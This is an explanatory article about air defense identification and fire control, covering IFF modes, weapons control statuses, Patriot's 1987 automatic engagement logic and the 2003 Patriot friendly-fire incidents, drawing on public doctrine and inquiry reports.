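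A fighter engagement zone gives returning pilots some extra protection. Missile crews there may fire only in self-defense or at targets that have been positively identified as hostile and assigned to them by higher authority. This is an exception, because the weapons control status generally sets the standard of identification in engagement zones.

### Identification is a separate task

Airspace control governs where an aircraft flies, while identification is the observers' judgment of what it is. The two are easy to confuse because they use the same radars and corridors, and because both can be positive or procedural. A fighter that flies down a published corridor and gives a valid coded reply is under procedural control but positively identified. An airliner may be under a civilian controller's positive control while the crew of a nearby battery still lists it as unknown.

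NATO divides identification into three methods. In cooperative identification, the aircraft answers a coded challenge or reports its identity over a secure data link. Non-cooperative identification relies on sensors that recognize an aircraft by its image, sound or electronic emissions. Procedural identification relies on the aircraft's altitude, speed and route. The first two correspond roughly to what US forces call positive identification.

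Under procedural identification, US forces assume that an aircraft is friendly as long as it follows the rules, although an enemy pilot who has worked out where the corridor is could follow them too. If an aircraft breaks the rules and nobody has positively identified it, US forces may assume that it is hostile.

When several aircraft appear to be flying together, crews may also give all of them the identity of one. This saves time, but an enemy following closely behind a returning fighter may be labeled friendly, and a friendly pilot close to an enemy formation may be labeled hostile.

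### How identification friend or foe works

The most common form of cooperative identification is IFF. An exchange takes a fraction of a second:

1. An interrogator, usually mounted with or near a radar, transmits a coded question toward the track on a frequency of 1,030 megahertz.
2. A transponder on the aircraft receives the question and checks whether it is one it should answer.
3. The transponder transmits a coded reply on 1,090 megahertz.
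4. The interrogator's computer checks the code. It works out the aircraft's distance from the time the reply took and its bearing from the direction of the antenna, and matches the reply to a radar track. At 100 kilometers, the signals need about two-thirds of a millisecond to travel there and back.
5. If the code is valid, the system can mark the track as friendly. If not, the track needs some other means of identification.

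The question can take several forms, called modes. Modes 1, 4 and 5 are military.

| Mode | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | The question is not encrypted. The transponder returns one of 32 short codes, which commanders can change on a schedule. | An enemy who learns the code can imitate it. |
| Mode 4 | The question is encrypted. A transponder with the right key replies with pulses whose timing depends on the question. | An aircraft or a battery with the wrong key can't complete the exchange. |
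| Mode 5 | The encryption is stronger, and the reply can carry more data, such as the aircraft's identity and position. | It also needs current keys, and some allied equipment can't use it yet. |

Anyone who overhears a Mode 1 code can repeat it until it changes. Overhearing a reply in a later mode, such as Mode 4, is much less useful because the next question will need a different reply.

After the shootdowns of 2003, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticized Mode 4's poor performance. NATO now calls Mode 4 obsolete and requires Mode 5 for platforms entering a theater of operations. The change is still incomplete. In reservations attached to NATO's 2024 manual, Denmark said some of its aircraft, ships and radars did not yet have Mode 5, and the Netherlands said it was still introducing the system.

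Mode 5 also allows a "lethal interrogation", a last challenge before firing that a transponder can answer even when the pilot has set it to standby. NATO wants commanders to control its use tightly and allow it only to prevent friendly fire. Crews must not use it to identify a track, likely in part because they might take the lack of a reply as proof that the aircraft is hostile.

### Why silence does not prove hostility

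The Joint Chiefs of Staff define IFF as a device whose signal positively identifies whatever carries it as friendly. Despite the name, it has no signal that means "foe". A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft may fail to reply for many reasons.

IFF may fail to identify a friendly aircraft because its transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with an old key. The aircraft's body may block the antenna during a turn. Jamming may drown out the reply, or replies from several aircraft may overlap. The battery's interrogator may also be broken, or its crew may not have loaded the current codes. Airliners carry civilian transponders, which do not answer Modes 4 and 5. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft that IFF had failed to identify.

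Interrogating the aircraft again helps with some of these problems. If overlapping replies garble one exchange in ten at random, three attempts will all fail only once in a thousand times. Repetition doesn't help with a broken transponder or a wrong key, because every attempt will fail.

The probability that a silent aircraft is an enemy also depends on how many enemy aircraft are flying. In the earlier invented example, four of 200 friendly aircraft fail to identify themselves each day. If ten enemy aircraft also come, and none can give a valid reply, then ten of the 14 silent aircraft are enemies, or 71 percent. If only one enemy comes, the figure falls to 20 percent. On a day without enemy aircraft, every silent aircraft is friendly, even though the equipment works as well as before.

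NATO therefore tells its forces to check interrogator data against at least one other source of identification. This may be a flight plan or a voice report that matches the radar track. Forces may also identify the aircraft visually, but NATO calls this difficult and risky.

### How a friend comes to look hostile

Hostile criteria can include leaving the published routes, as well as a missing code or an apparent attack. The corridors protect pilots who stay inside them but can endanger a pilot who strays, since a breach of procedure can count against the aircraft.

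The danger is greatest when an aircraft has transponder trouble and also leaves its corridor or misses its time. Suppose six of the 200 friendly aircraft, or 3 percent, stray in this way. If straying were unrelated to transponder trouble, an aircraft with both problems would occur only about once every eight days. But battle damage can knock out a transponder, a radio and the navigation equipment at once, and it gives the pilot a strong reason to take the shortest way home. If two of the four silent aircraft also stray, two aircraft a day have both problems.

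The number of friendly aircraft classed as hostile depends on how the criteria are worded. If either a missing code or a breach of procedure is enough, eight of the 200 count as hostile (the four without a code, two of which also breach procedure, and four others that only breach procedure). Requiring both reduces the number to two.

Stricter criteria can miss an enemy. One who has discovered the corridor and flies along it in silence would count as hostile under the first rule but not under the second. Commanders could add a third condition, for instance that the aircraft must be heading toward a defended place. This would do little to protect the damaged fighter, which is flying straight toward its own defended base.

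A second source of evidence would help more, provided it reaches the battery in time. If another radar has tracked the fighter since it left enemy territory, or a wingman reports the damage by radio, someone can identify the fighter positively before the breach counts against it.

### From controlling aircraft to controlling fires

The Joint Chiefs of Staff use "positive control" and "procedural control" for methods of controlling airspace. The 2020 edition of the U.S. Army's FM 3-01 repeats the joint definitions, which concern aircraft, but also applies the terms to fires, meaning the use of air defense weapons. It states that commanders exercise positive control through fire control orders. Its procedural controls include air defense warnings, rules of engagement, published identification criteria and weapons control statuses.

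The terms now have three related uses:

| Task | Positive | Procedural |
|---|---|---|
| Directing an aircraft | A controller tracks the aircraft and instructs the pilot | The pilot follows published routes, altitudes and times |
| Identifying a track | The crew has physical evidence, such as a coded reply or a visual sighting | The crew relies on whether the aircraft follows the rules |
| Controlling a shot | A commander gives an order about one track | The crew applies a status and criteria set beforehand |

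The Army's usage has some basis in joint doctrine. The Joint Chiefs write that procedural control can activate a block of airspace through "updates to weapons control status", and NATO uses almost the same words. The two are connected because a change of status affects how safely aircraft can use the area. In a high-density airspace control zone, which planners create where many aircraft and weapons operate close together, the ground commander can limit who enters and order a more restrictive status. The airspace control authority establishes a weapons free zone, and the area air defense commander declares the status inside it. Planners are supposed to route low-level corridors around such zones.

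The Army's definition also differs slightly from the one in the 2014 joint manual, using "detection" of aircraft where the manual has "direction". This may be a copying error or may come from a later joint edition. Either way, the change loses part of the meaning, because detecting an aircraft is not the same as controlling it.

The Army classes rules of engagement as procedural controls and fire control orders as positive controls, but it also lists fire control orders as a category of the rules of engagement. The orders probably fall under both because the rules for using them are set in advance, while each order responds to events at the time.

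Calling a weapons control status a procedural control highlights an important limit, which is that a rule set in advance contains no information about any particular aircraft. A commander who declares weapons tight at noon can't know what will appear on the screen at two o'clock, so the crew or a higher headquarters still has to find evidence about each track. With a fire control order, somebody has at least considered the track in question.

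That person can still be wrong. A sector commander might order a battery to engage an aircraft solely because it is silent and outside its corridor. The shot would be under positive control, but the identification would be procedural, and the aircraft could be the damaged fighter. Conversely, a controller may be guiding a friendly pilot by radio while a battery that never received the friendly label prepares to fire under its standing rules. Positive control of the aircraft protects the pilot only if the controller and the battery share what they know.

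### How Patriot and Avenger combine the two

Among the modes of control, centralized control counts as positive control of a battery's shots, while decentralized and autonomous operations are mainly procedural.

The U.S. Army expects its units to work under a mix of positive and procedural control that varies with the weapon. Patriot crews typically wait for an order before engaging an aircraft, so their shots are mostly under positive control. Procedural controls still apply because they help determine how the track is labeled.

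Avenger crews more often act on their own sighting and the control status in force, so their shots are mostly under procedural control. The Army says the chain of approvals it uses for other engagements generally doesn't apply to Avenger, or to the guns that defend bases against rockets and mortar rounds, because their targets, which include small drones, leave too little time for it.

The area air defense commander can still limit what these crews may do. According to the U.S. Air Force, that commander sets conditions based on the threat level and the complexity of the engagements. The short-range units usually work for a ground commander or another component of the force, and they coordinate with the region or sector air defense commander.

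This makes the airspace control plan especially important for Avenger. The Army wants crews to have early warning of approaching aircraft and a working plan that shows where friendly aircraft should be, since there may be no time to ask about a track. A crew that knows two friendly helicopters will pass along a valley at 6:00 has reason to hesitate when it hears rotors there at 6:02.

Visual identification has its own limits. NATO notes that people who aim air defense weapons by eye normally have only a short time to decide. A helicopter that comes out of low cloud 2 kilometers away at 250 kilometers per hour will pass overhead in 29 seconds, and the weapon crew needs part of that time to recognize its shape, aim and fire. Under weapons free, the crew may be able to identify the helicopter as friendly only because it is following a published route.

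## How the statuses act on automatic engagement software

An Avenger crew remembers its weapons control status and applies it by eye. A Patriot crew must also enter the status into a computer, which checks tracks against it and, in automatic mode, can launch a missile without a human command.

The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes this software in detail. The Army wrote the manual for battery crews before Patriot could engage ballistic missiles, and released it to the public in 1994. Engineers have upgraded Patriot several times since, so the manual explains the design's logic but may not match today's settings.

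### From a spoken order to a switch

In the 1987 design, when a sector commander orders weapons tight by voice, someone at the battery's console presses the TIGHT switch, one of three. The other two are marked HOLD and FREE. Pressing one switch turns the others off, and if nobody presses any, the computer applies weapons tight. A status panel in the control station shows the setting. The panel also shows the air defense warning, according to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a class presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Bertuccelli, 2004).

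The battalion can also change a battery's setting over its data link, and the battery's computer accepts the change automatically. But when a new status arrives by voice or chat, a person has to enter the matching setting, and the computer keeps applying the old one until they do.

The three switches apply to the battery's whole tracking sector, except for any blocks of airspace that have their own status. The Army calls these blocks weapons control volumes. A crew might set weapons hold around an area where friendly aircraft refuel and weapons tight everywhere else. The computer applies a volume's status only if someone has marked the volume as active in a table and pressed a separate switch, AREAS ENABLE.

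The computer then applies these rules to decide whether it may engage a track automatically:

| Label on the track | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | No | No | No |
| Unknown | No | No | Yes |
| Hostile | No | Yes | Yes |

The rules resemble the definitions of the three statuses but omit parts of them. The 1987 software engages nothing automatically in a weapons hold area, even in self-defense, so a person must command the shot. But it lets the crew manually engage a hostile track under weapons hold even when nobody has ordered the shot and the battery is not under attack, so only the crew's obedience to the weapons hold order prevents such an engagement.

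The software also has no label for neutral aircraft. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual lists six identities: four kinds of friend, plus unknown and hostile. A crew that recognizes an airliner must therefore label it friendly to protect it. If the airliner stays unknown, it is eligible for automatic engagement under weapons free, whatever the rules of engagement provide for neutral aircraft.

### How the computer labels a track

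Patriot has separate settings for identification and engagement. In manual identification mode, every track starts as unknown and a person assigns its identity. In automatic identification mode, the computer gives each track a score and revises it every few seconds.

A track gains points for friendly behavior, such as flying in a safe passage corridor, and loses them for behavior the Army treats as a sign of an enemy, such as entering a prohibited area or jamming the radar. The track becomes an assumed friend or a friend with enough positive points, becomes hostile with enough negative points, and is otherwise unknown. A valid reply in Mode 4, the encrypted identification mode of the time, makes the track a "true friend" whatever its score.

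The point values are secret, but according to the manual there are separate sets for peacetime, increased alert and wartime. The choice of set can matter as much as the weapons control status. Suppose a track becomes hostile at minus 60 points, and a damaged fighter without a working transponder approaches from the enemy's side of the border and crosses a prohibited area. If the peacetime set deducts 20 points for each of these actions, the fighter scores minus 40 and is unknown. If the wartime set deducts 35 for each, it scores minus 70 and is hostile. Under weapons tight, switching from the peacetime set to the wartime set makes the fighter eligible for automatic engagement without a change in weapons control status.

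The Army preferred automatic identification because it considered the computer faster, more reliable and more consistent than operators, who could then concentrate on unusual cases. It told batteries to use this mode even when a higher headquarters held identification authority. The headquarters or the crew could overrule the computer's label, but it stood until one of them did. Under the eligibility rules, a hostile label from the software counted the same as one from a commander.

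### From label to launch

Once a track is eligible, the computer goes through the same calculations in both engagement modes:

1. It checks whether the track threatens a defended place. Each place has a priority from 1 to 8, and the battery doesn't count as a defended place unless someone has entered it as one.
2. It calculates how long the battery can wait. If the track will reach the place in 100 seconds and an interceptor needs 30 seconds to fly there, the last useful moment to launch is 70 seconds away.
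3. It puts the track in a queue. Tracks that threaten more important places come first, and within each priority the computer moves up any track with less than 10 seconds left for a launch.
4. It predicts where an interceptor launched now would meet the track, and estimates when a shot will first have a good chance of success.

In semi-automatic mode, the computer stops there and waits for a crew member to select a track from the queue and press ENGAGE. If the battalion is directing the fight, its operator sends an engagement command to the battery, where a crew member acknowledges the alert and presses ENGAGE. The computer then handles much of the rest, including choosing the launcher and guiding the missile.

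In automatic mode, the computer works through the queue and engages tracks without waiting for anyone to press the button. The crew watches and can intervene. One operator starts and monitors engagements at one console, while another at the second console makes sure the battery doesn't engage friendly aircraft.

Just before launch, the computer checks the track once more. It drops the engagement if the track's label has changed to friendly or if someone has ordered the battery to cease fire, hold fire or engage hold. It also sends a final IFF challenge. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the shot. A valid reply in Mode 1 or in Mode 3/A, which civilian air traffic controllers also use, puts an engage hold on the track. This challenge could save an airliner that the computer had left as unknown. If the battery's IFF equipment isn't working, the computer skips the challenge and continues the launch.

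Centralized control does not guarantee that a person approves each shot. In the 1987 design, the battalion's control center can itself run in automatic mode if its batteries are in automatic mode and under centralized control. The battalion's computer then chooses a battery and sends the command to engage, while the people at this higher headquarters may only be watching.

### How long the crew has to intervene

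Before a battle, the crew or battalion sets an "operator override time" of 0 to 30 seconds. In automatic mode, a track must stay in the queue for at least that long before the computer engages it. If the time is set to zero, the crew has no guaranteed time to override the computer.

The computer doesn't use all the time that the geometry allows. Roughly, it launches at the later of two moments:

*launch time* = max(*F*, *W*),

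where *F* is the time until a shot first has a good chance of success and *W* is the override time. The last useful moment to launch is

*L* = *T* − *M*,

where *T* is the time until the track reaches the defended place and *M* is the interceptor's flight time.

If a good shot is already possible against the track that is 100 seconds away, and the override time is 10 seconds, the computer launches after 10 seconds, although it could have waited 70. In semi-automatic mode, the crew could use most of that extra minute to call the battalion or check the track against a flight plan. But launching early may leave time for a second shot if the first one misses.

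The display can make those 10 seconds harder to use. The computer reorders its queue every second, but the crew's list keeps the old order until an operator presses a switch to refresh it. A blinking track number means the list is out of date. An operator who hasn't refreshed it may be studying the track at the top while the computer prepares to fire at another one.

After launch, the crew may still be able to stop the missile. One drastic way in the 1987 design was to switch off the radar's transmissions, which destroyed every missile the battery had in flight. Switching them off also made the battery lose all its tracks, including those of any real attackers.

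Ballistic missiles leave even less time. Bertuccelli roughly estimates 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds before launch. These figures come from a student's slides, so they show only the scale of the problem. The crew may have only a little over a minute before impact, and a slow verification would take nearly all of it.

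The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) tells crews to "fight in the automatic TBM engagement mode" (TBM means tactical ballistic missile). It warns that the operator has very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a TBM. Aircraft engagements are supervised more strictly. In a defense designed purely against ballistic missiles, batteries engage aircraft only when a higher authority directs it and it doesn't interfere with missile defense.

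The manual leaves the details of the missile software to a companion volume and a secret manual. The public therefore knows roughly how the 1987 software labeled aircraft, but much less about the exact tests that later versions use to recognize a missile.

### One unknown track under every combination

The weapons control status determines which tracks are eligible for engagement, and the engagement mode determines whether the computer needs a command before it fires. A crew can combine any status with either mode. The table shows what happens to an unidentified aircraft that does not answer IFF, assuming that its score leaves it unknown and that it is not attacking the battery.

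| Status | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | The computer does not recommend a shot. The crew may fire only if ordered. | The computer does not fire. The crew may fire only if ordered. |
| Weapons tight | The computer does not recommend a shot. The crew may not fire unless someone with the authority declares the aircraft hostile. | The computer does not fire. The crew is under the same limit. |
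| Weapons free | If the aircraft threatens a defended place, the computer puts it in the queue. Nothing happens until someone commands the engagement. | If the aircraft threatens a defended place, the computer fires when the time comes, unless the crew stops it. |

Whether a battery is in automatic or semi-automatic mode makes a difference to unknown aircraft only under weapons free. A commander can therefore protect them by ordering weapons tight, which stops the computer from firing at them, or by keeping the batteries in semi-automatic mode, which lets the crew fire but requires someone to make that decision.

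If the software changes an aircraft's label from unknown to hostile, weapons tight no longer protects it. In automatic mode, the computer can fire on it just as it could under weapons free. In semi-automatic mode, the aircraft appears in the queue and a person has a chance to question the label.

If the operators don't act because they are confused, distracted or arguing about a track, a battery in automatic mode fires and one in semi-automatic mode doesn't. Firing may stop an enemy missile or kill a friendly pilot.

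Launcher settings can add another barrier to automatic firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes units that left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire. This gave commanders time for a second look. It also meant that when an eligible track was waiting, an order to make the launchers ready was in effect an order to shoot.

### Stopping the computer from engaging one track

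An engage hold suits a crew that is defending against many attackers and has doubts about one of them, because the computer can still engage the others automatically. Switching the whole battery to semi-automatic mode would also protect the doubtful aircraft, but the crew would have to command every other shot by hand.

Suppose six tracks are approaching a port and the battery is in automatic mode under weapons free. A wingman reports that one may be a friendly aircraft with a dead radio. The crew puts an engage hold on that track, and the computer keeps engaging the other five. If a later report confirms that the aircraft is friendly, the crew can change the track's label. If it turns out to be an enemy, someone can still command the engagement.

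An engage hold doesn't change how the computer classifies a track. The aircraft may still be labeled unknown or hostile, so removing the hold exposes it to engagement again. In the 1987 design, when a battalion operator told the computer to process a track for engagement, the computer also canceled any engage hold or cease fire order on it.

The hold can also disappear if a battery drops a track, because the battery then discards all the information about that aircraft. The battalion can restore the history if other batteries have been following the same aircraft. A battery working alone would presumably pick the aircraft up again as a new track with no hold.

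The biggest limitation of an engage hold is that someone must doubt the track before the computer fires, so the hold does nothing about an error that looks convincing on the screen.

### When the computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile

Weapons tight relies on labels that Patriot's software helps to assign, so the order depends partly on the software it is meant to restrict.

This dependence is stronger when aircraft and missiles have different statuses, because the computer must classify a track by type to determine which status applies. If it mistakes an aircraft for a missile, it applies the rules for missiles instead of the commander's careful rules for aircraft.

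Suppose a Patriot battery stands beside an air base. The sector commander has ordered weapons tight against aircraft and weapons free against ballistic missiles. The crew uses semi-automatic mode for aircraft and automatic mode for ballistic missiles, with an override time of 10 seconds.

A friendly fighter is returning with a dead transponder. It is outside its corridor, 30 kilometers from the base, and descending steeply at 300 meters per second, so it will arrive in 100 seconds. The result depends on what the software takes it to be:

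| The software classifies the fighter as | Label | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aircraft | Unknown | Weapons tight, semi-automatic | No shot |
| A ballistic missile | Hostile | Weapons free, automatic | The computer can fire after 10 seconds |
| An anti-radiation missile | Hostile | Self-defense, whatever the status | The crew may fire at once |

When the software identifies the fighter's type correctly, the fighter is not an eligible target, and even if it were, a person would have to command the shot. Mistaking the fighter for a ballistic missile removes both protections. The software then labels it hostile and applies a more permissive status and a mode in which no person has to command the shot. The last IFF challenge doesn't help either, because the transponder can't reply.

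Ordering weapons tight for ballistic missiles as well would make no difference, since the supposed missile is already labeled hostile. Ordering weapons hold for them would stop the automatic shot, but it would also stop automatic shots at real ballistic missiles, which is a serious drawback when a crew has about a minute to act.

Semi-automatic mode for missiles would give the crew up to 70 seconds in this case. Whether that saves the pilot depends on what evidence the crew has and whether they check it. Ignoring air resistance, a ballistic missile with a range of 300 kilometers comes down at about √(9.8 × 300,000), or 1,700 meters per second, nearly six times as fast as the fighter, so an operator who checks the speed has good reason to reject the classification. Checking the speed would be less useful if the software had misclassified the fighter as an anti-radiation missile, because those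 fly at speeds closer to a fighter's.

A weapons hold volume around the base's approach route would protect the fighter if it applied to every type of target. In the 1987 design, the computer engages nothing automatically inside such a volume, so a wrong classification does no harm unless a person acts on it. A volume that applied only to aircraft would not protect a fighter that the computer had classified as a missile. But if a real missile came down the same route, the crew would have to notice it and fire by hand.

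Rare errors of this kind can still matter. Suppose the software mistakes one in 5,000 friendly flights for a missile, and 500 friendly flights cross the sector each day. It would then mislabel a friendly flight about once every ten days. If the enemy fires 20 missiles in those ten days, 20 of the 21 missile labels are correct. A crew would learn from experience that the label is nearly always right, which makes the false one harder to question.

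These figures are invented, but Patriot did misclassify friendly aircraft as missiles in 2003.

### Where the automatic mode came from

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. He once asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the logic of the automatic mode came from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational US system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s.

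Safeguard was built to intercept nuclear warheads near the edge of space. Once someone had given permission to start, the computer mostly fought the battle by itself. Hawley considers this reasonable for Safeguard. Few friendly aircraft fly that high, and in a nuclear war, letting a warhead through would do far more harm than a mistaken shot.

Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners, returning fighters and damaged aircraft that don't behave as expected. Hawley calls its engagement logic "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases. Hawley took part in studies before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 that supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft.

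The story about Safeguard rests on one engineer's answer, which Hawley recounted decades later, so it isn't strong evidence that Patriot's engineers copied the automatic mode from that system. The argument about Patriot's surroundings doesn't depend on the story, because even an automatic mode written from scratch would have to tell friends from enemies in crowded airspace.

Hawley writes that the first guidance directed crews not to use automatic mode, but the U.S. Army's 1987 manual calls it the preferred engagement mode because of the expected intensity of future conflicts. Policy may have changed in the three years between that guidance and the manual, and Hawley recalls people in the Army who favored automatic mode from the start. The manual is the better evidence for what the Army recommended in 1987. It also gives the main argument for automation, which is that a crew pressing a button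 for every target could not keep up with a mass attack. Hawley accepts that argument for large ballistic missile raids.

Hawley's main criticism is that automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators can influence the computer during an engagement. This is somewhat overstated, because under the 1987 manual crews could set the override time, create weapons hold volumes, change a label or put an engage hold on a track.

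But most of these controls either require a decision before the track appears or depend on an operator noticing a problem within seconds. None of them makes the computer refer a track to an operator when the evidence about it is mixed. A track that barely reaches the hostile score is as eligible for engagement as one that has dropped a bomb. An attentive crew could do a lot with these controls against aircraft several minutes away, but Hawley's description is close to accurate when the target is a supposed missile.

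### Aegis and counter-rocket guns

Crews of the US Navy's Aegis system, which controls the air defenses of cruisers and destroyers, can similarly prepare "doctrine statements", rules for how the computer treats tracks with certain features, such as a particular speed, height or direction. In some modes, a sailor must approve each engagement. In the most automatic mode, called Auto-Special, the system fires at tracks that match the rules unless someone stops it.

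Aegis lets a crew set narrower rules for automatic fire than a single weapons-free switch would. A captain might allow it only against very fast, low objects heading straight for the ship, and require approval for everything else. An airliner is then less likely to meet the rules for automatic fire. The system still depends on correct data, because a computer with the wrong height or speed for an aircraft will apply the wrong rule to it.

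Guns that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds have even less time than Patriot. The land-based Phalanx, one of the U.S. Army's air defense systems, is a version of a naval gun with its own radar and a computer that can search for a target, track it and aim without help. A mortar round may be in the air for only 20 or 30 seconds, so people have to make most decisions beforehand, such as where the gun may point and when it may fire.

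These guns are less likely than Patriot to mistake an aircraft for a target. A mortar round is small and follows a simple arc, so few aircraft look like one on radar. The guns' short range also limits how many aircraft an error could endanger. But a helicopter landing at the base may cross the line of fire, so the crew needs to know where it is even when the mortar round has been classified correctly.

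## The three Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements. According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two brought down friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto the aircraft.

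The British government published a summary of its inquiry into the first shootdown. The US Army's inquiry reports are secret, and US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, released only short statements. Much of the public detail about the second shootdown comes from Hawley, whose team read inquiry documents, and from a writer who corresponded with him. None of these sources gives the weapons control status in any of the three incidents, so one can only infer it, where possible, from what the crews and computers did.

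### The Tornado over Kuwait

Tornado ZG710, a Royal Air Force (RAF) strike aircraft with a crew of two, was shot down while returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the RAF board of inquiry's findings, puts the shootdown at 11:48 p.m. Greenwich time on March 22. Some accounts date it to March 23 because it was 2:48 a.m. in Kuwait.

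The crew had no sign of trouble. Before the engines started, ground crew had tested the aircraft's encrypted Mode 4 identification and found it working. A British Rapier missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported no fault. On the way back into Kuwaiti airspace, the crew noted that the IFF switches were set correctly. The pilot then began descending toward the base at the published speeds and heights.

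A US Army Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, mainly to protect ground troops. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery's operators were newly trained, had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before, and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Tornado appeared on their screen as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The battery interrogated the track and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

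The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 meters). FlightGlobal gives the range as 25 kilometers. Both men died instantly, and neither had tried to eject. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710*, a page that users can edit, names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The software mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were too broad. Engineers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path matched them as the aircraft began its descent. The lack of an IFF reply also counted toward the classification. The board concluded that a valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

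Both the Patriot battery and the Tornado had IFF problems. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because it lost power, and that the cockpit might not have shown the failure. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission. The board thought the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, but if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the codes would not have helped on this flight.

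The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion by radio through a neighboring battery, which had voice and data links. The board called this "autonomous" operation, although the battery was not autonomous in the Army's sense because it could still pass messages. It lacked the wider air picture, which the board thought would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Ministry of Defence does not mention any attempt to consult the battalion during that minute.

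### Two findings on the same shot

Central Command and the British government published their conclusions in May 2004. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's transponder. Its investigators found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined.

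The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules and that the transponder had failed. But it also criticized the rules themselves, and it listed eight contributory factors:

- Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles
- the rules of engagement for those missiles
- Patriot firing doctrine and crew training
- the battery's autonomous operation
- the battery's IFF procedures
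- the fault in the Tornado's IFF
- aircraft routes and airspace control measures
- orders and instructions, including misleading guidance to aircrew on flying without IFF

Some of these involved more than the transponder. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognizing false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The return procedures did not properly account for where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. A pilot could use the procedure for aircraft with failed IFF only after discovering the failure.

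Caplin (2004), the junior defense minister who reported the findings to Parliament, singled out the failed IFF, the wide classification criteria and the rules of engagement. He said the rules were not robust enough to stop a friendly aircraft without working IFF from being classified as a missile.

The two findings are compatible because Central Command judged whether the crew had obeyed the rules in force, while the British board also asked whether those rules were good enough. The word "perceived" matters in the American finding because the right of self-defense covered a crew that wrongly believed it was under attack.

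### Why the control status made no difference

If Patriot had shown the Tornado as an unknown aircraft, the weapons control status would have mattered a great deal, because only weapons free would have let the crew fire without an order or a hostile label.

The crew instead saw a missile heading for their own radar. That made the shot self-defense, so the rules let them fire under any control status, even a weapons hold across Kuwait, without permission from the sector or region commander.

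A single wrong classification therefore removed two safeguards, the required standard of identification and the need for permission. This could happen even if neither the air commander nor the battalion made a mistake about this aircraft.

### Who fired at the Tornado

Accounts differ on whether a person or the computer launched the missile. Bertuccelli's 2004 class presentation at MIT describes the Patriot shootdowns as believed to be automatic. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre's 2016 report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says the battery was in a mode that required human approval for each engagement. In this account, the operator accepted the computer's classification and authorized the shot.

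The British summary is the best evidence, and it supports Scharre's version, although it doesn't specify the mode. According to the summary, "the Patriot crew launched the missile" and had about a minute to decide whether to engage. In automatic mode, they would have been deciding whether to stop the computer. Scharre later wrote in *Army of None* that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. Scharre's report misdates the shootdown to March 24, but this error is minor compared with its agreement with the British summary on who decided.

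There is some evidence, however, that at least some batteries were already in automatic mode when commanders had them put their launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost. Hawley writes that this allowed the system to "remain in automatic engagement mode" without firing.

Both accounts could be right, because a Patriot crew can choose different modes for different kinds of target. The battery in the later F/A-18 shootdown was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but required a human command against anti-radiation missiles. If the Tornado battery had the same settings, it could accurately be called automatic even though a person had to approve this shot. No public source confirms that it did, but it is fairly safe to conclude that the crew chose to fire and that the battery was probably in semi-automatic mode for this kind of target.

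The word "autonomous" may have added to the confusion. The board used it for a battery working without direct links to its battalion. FlightGlobal writes that the missing communications equipment restricted the battery to "autonomous mode", which a reader could easily take to mean that the computer was firing by itself.

### The F-16 near Najaf

The second incident took place on March 24, near Najaf, Iraq. A Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a HARM anti-radiation missile at the radar. The missile hit the radar, but nobody was hurt. The Patriot battery did not fire.

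Sources disagree slightly about the date. FlightGlobal gives March 25. Associated Press (2003), writing that week, placed the incident on Monday, March 24, the day after the Tornado shootdown by local time. SpaceNews, reporting on the Defense Science Board's later review of the incidents, puts it two days after the shootdown, which also fits March 24 if the shootdown is dated March 22.

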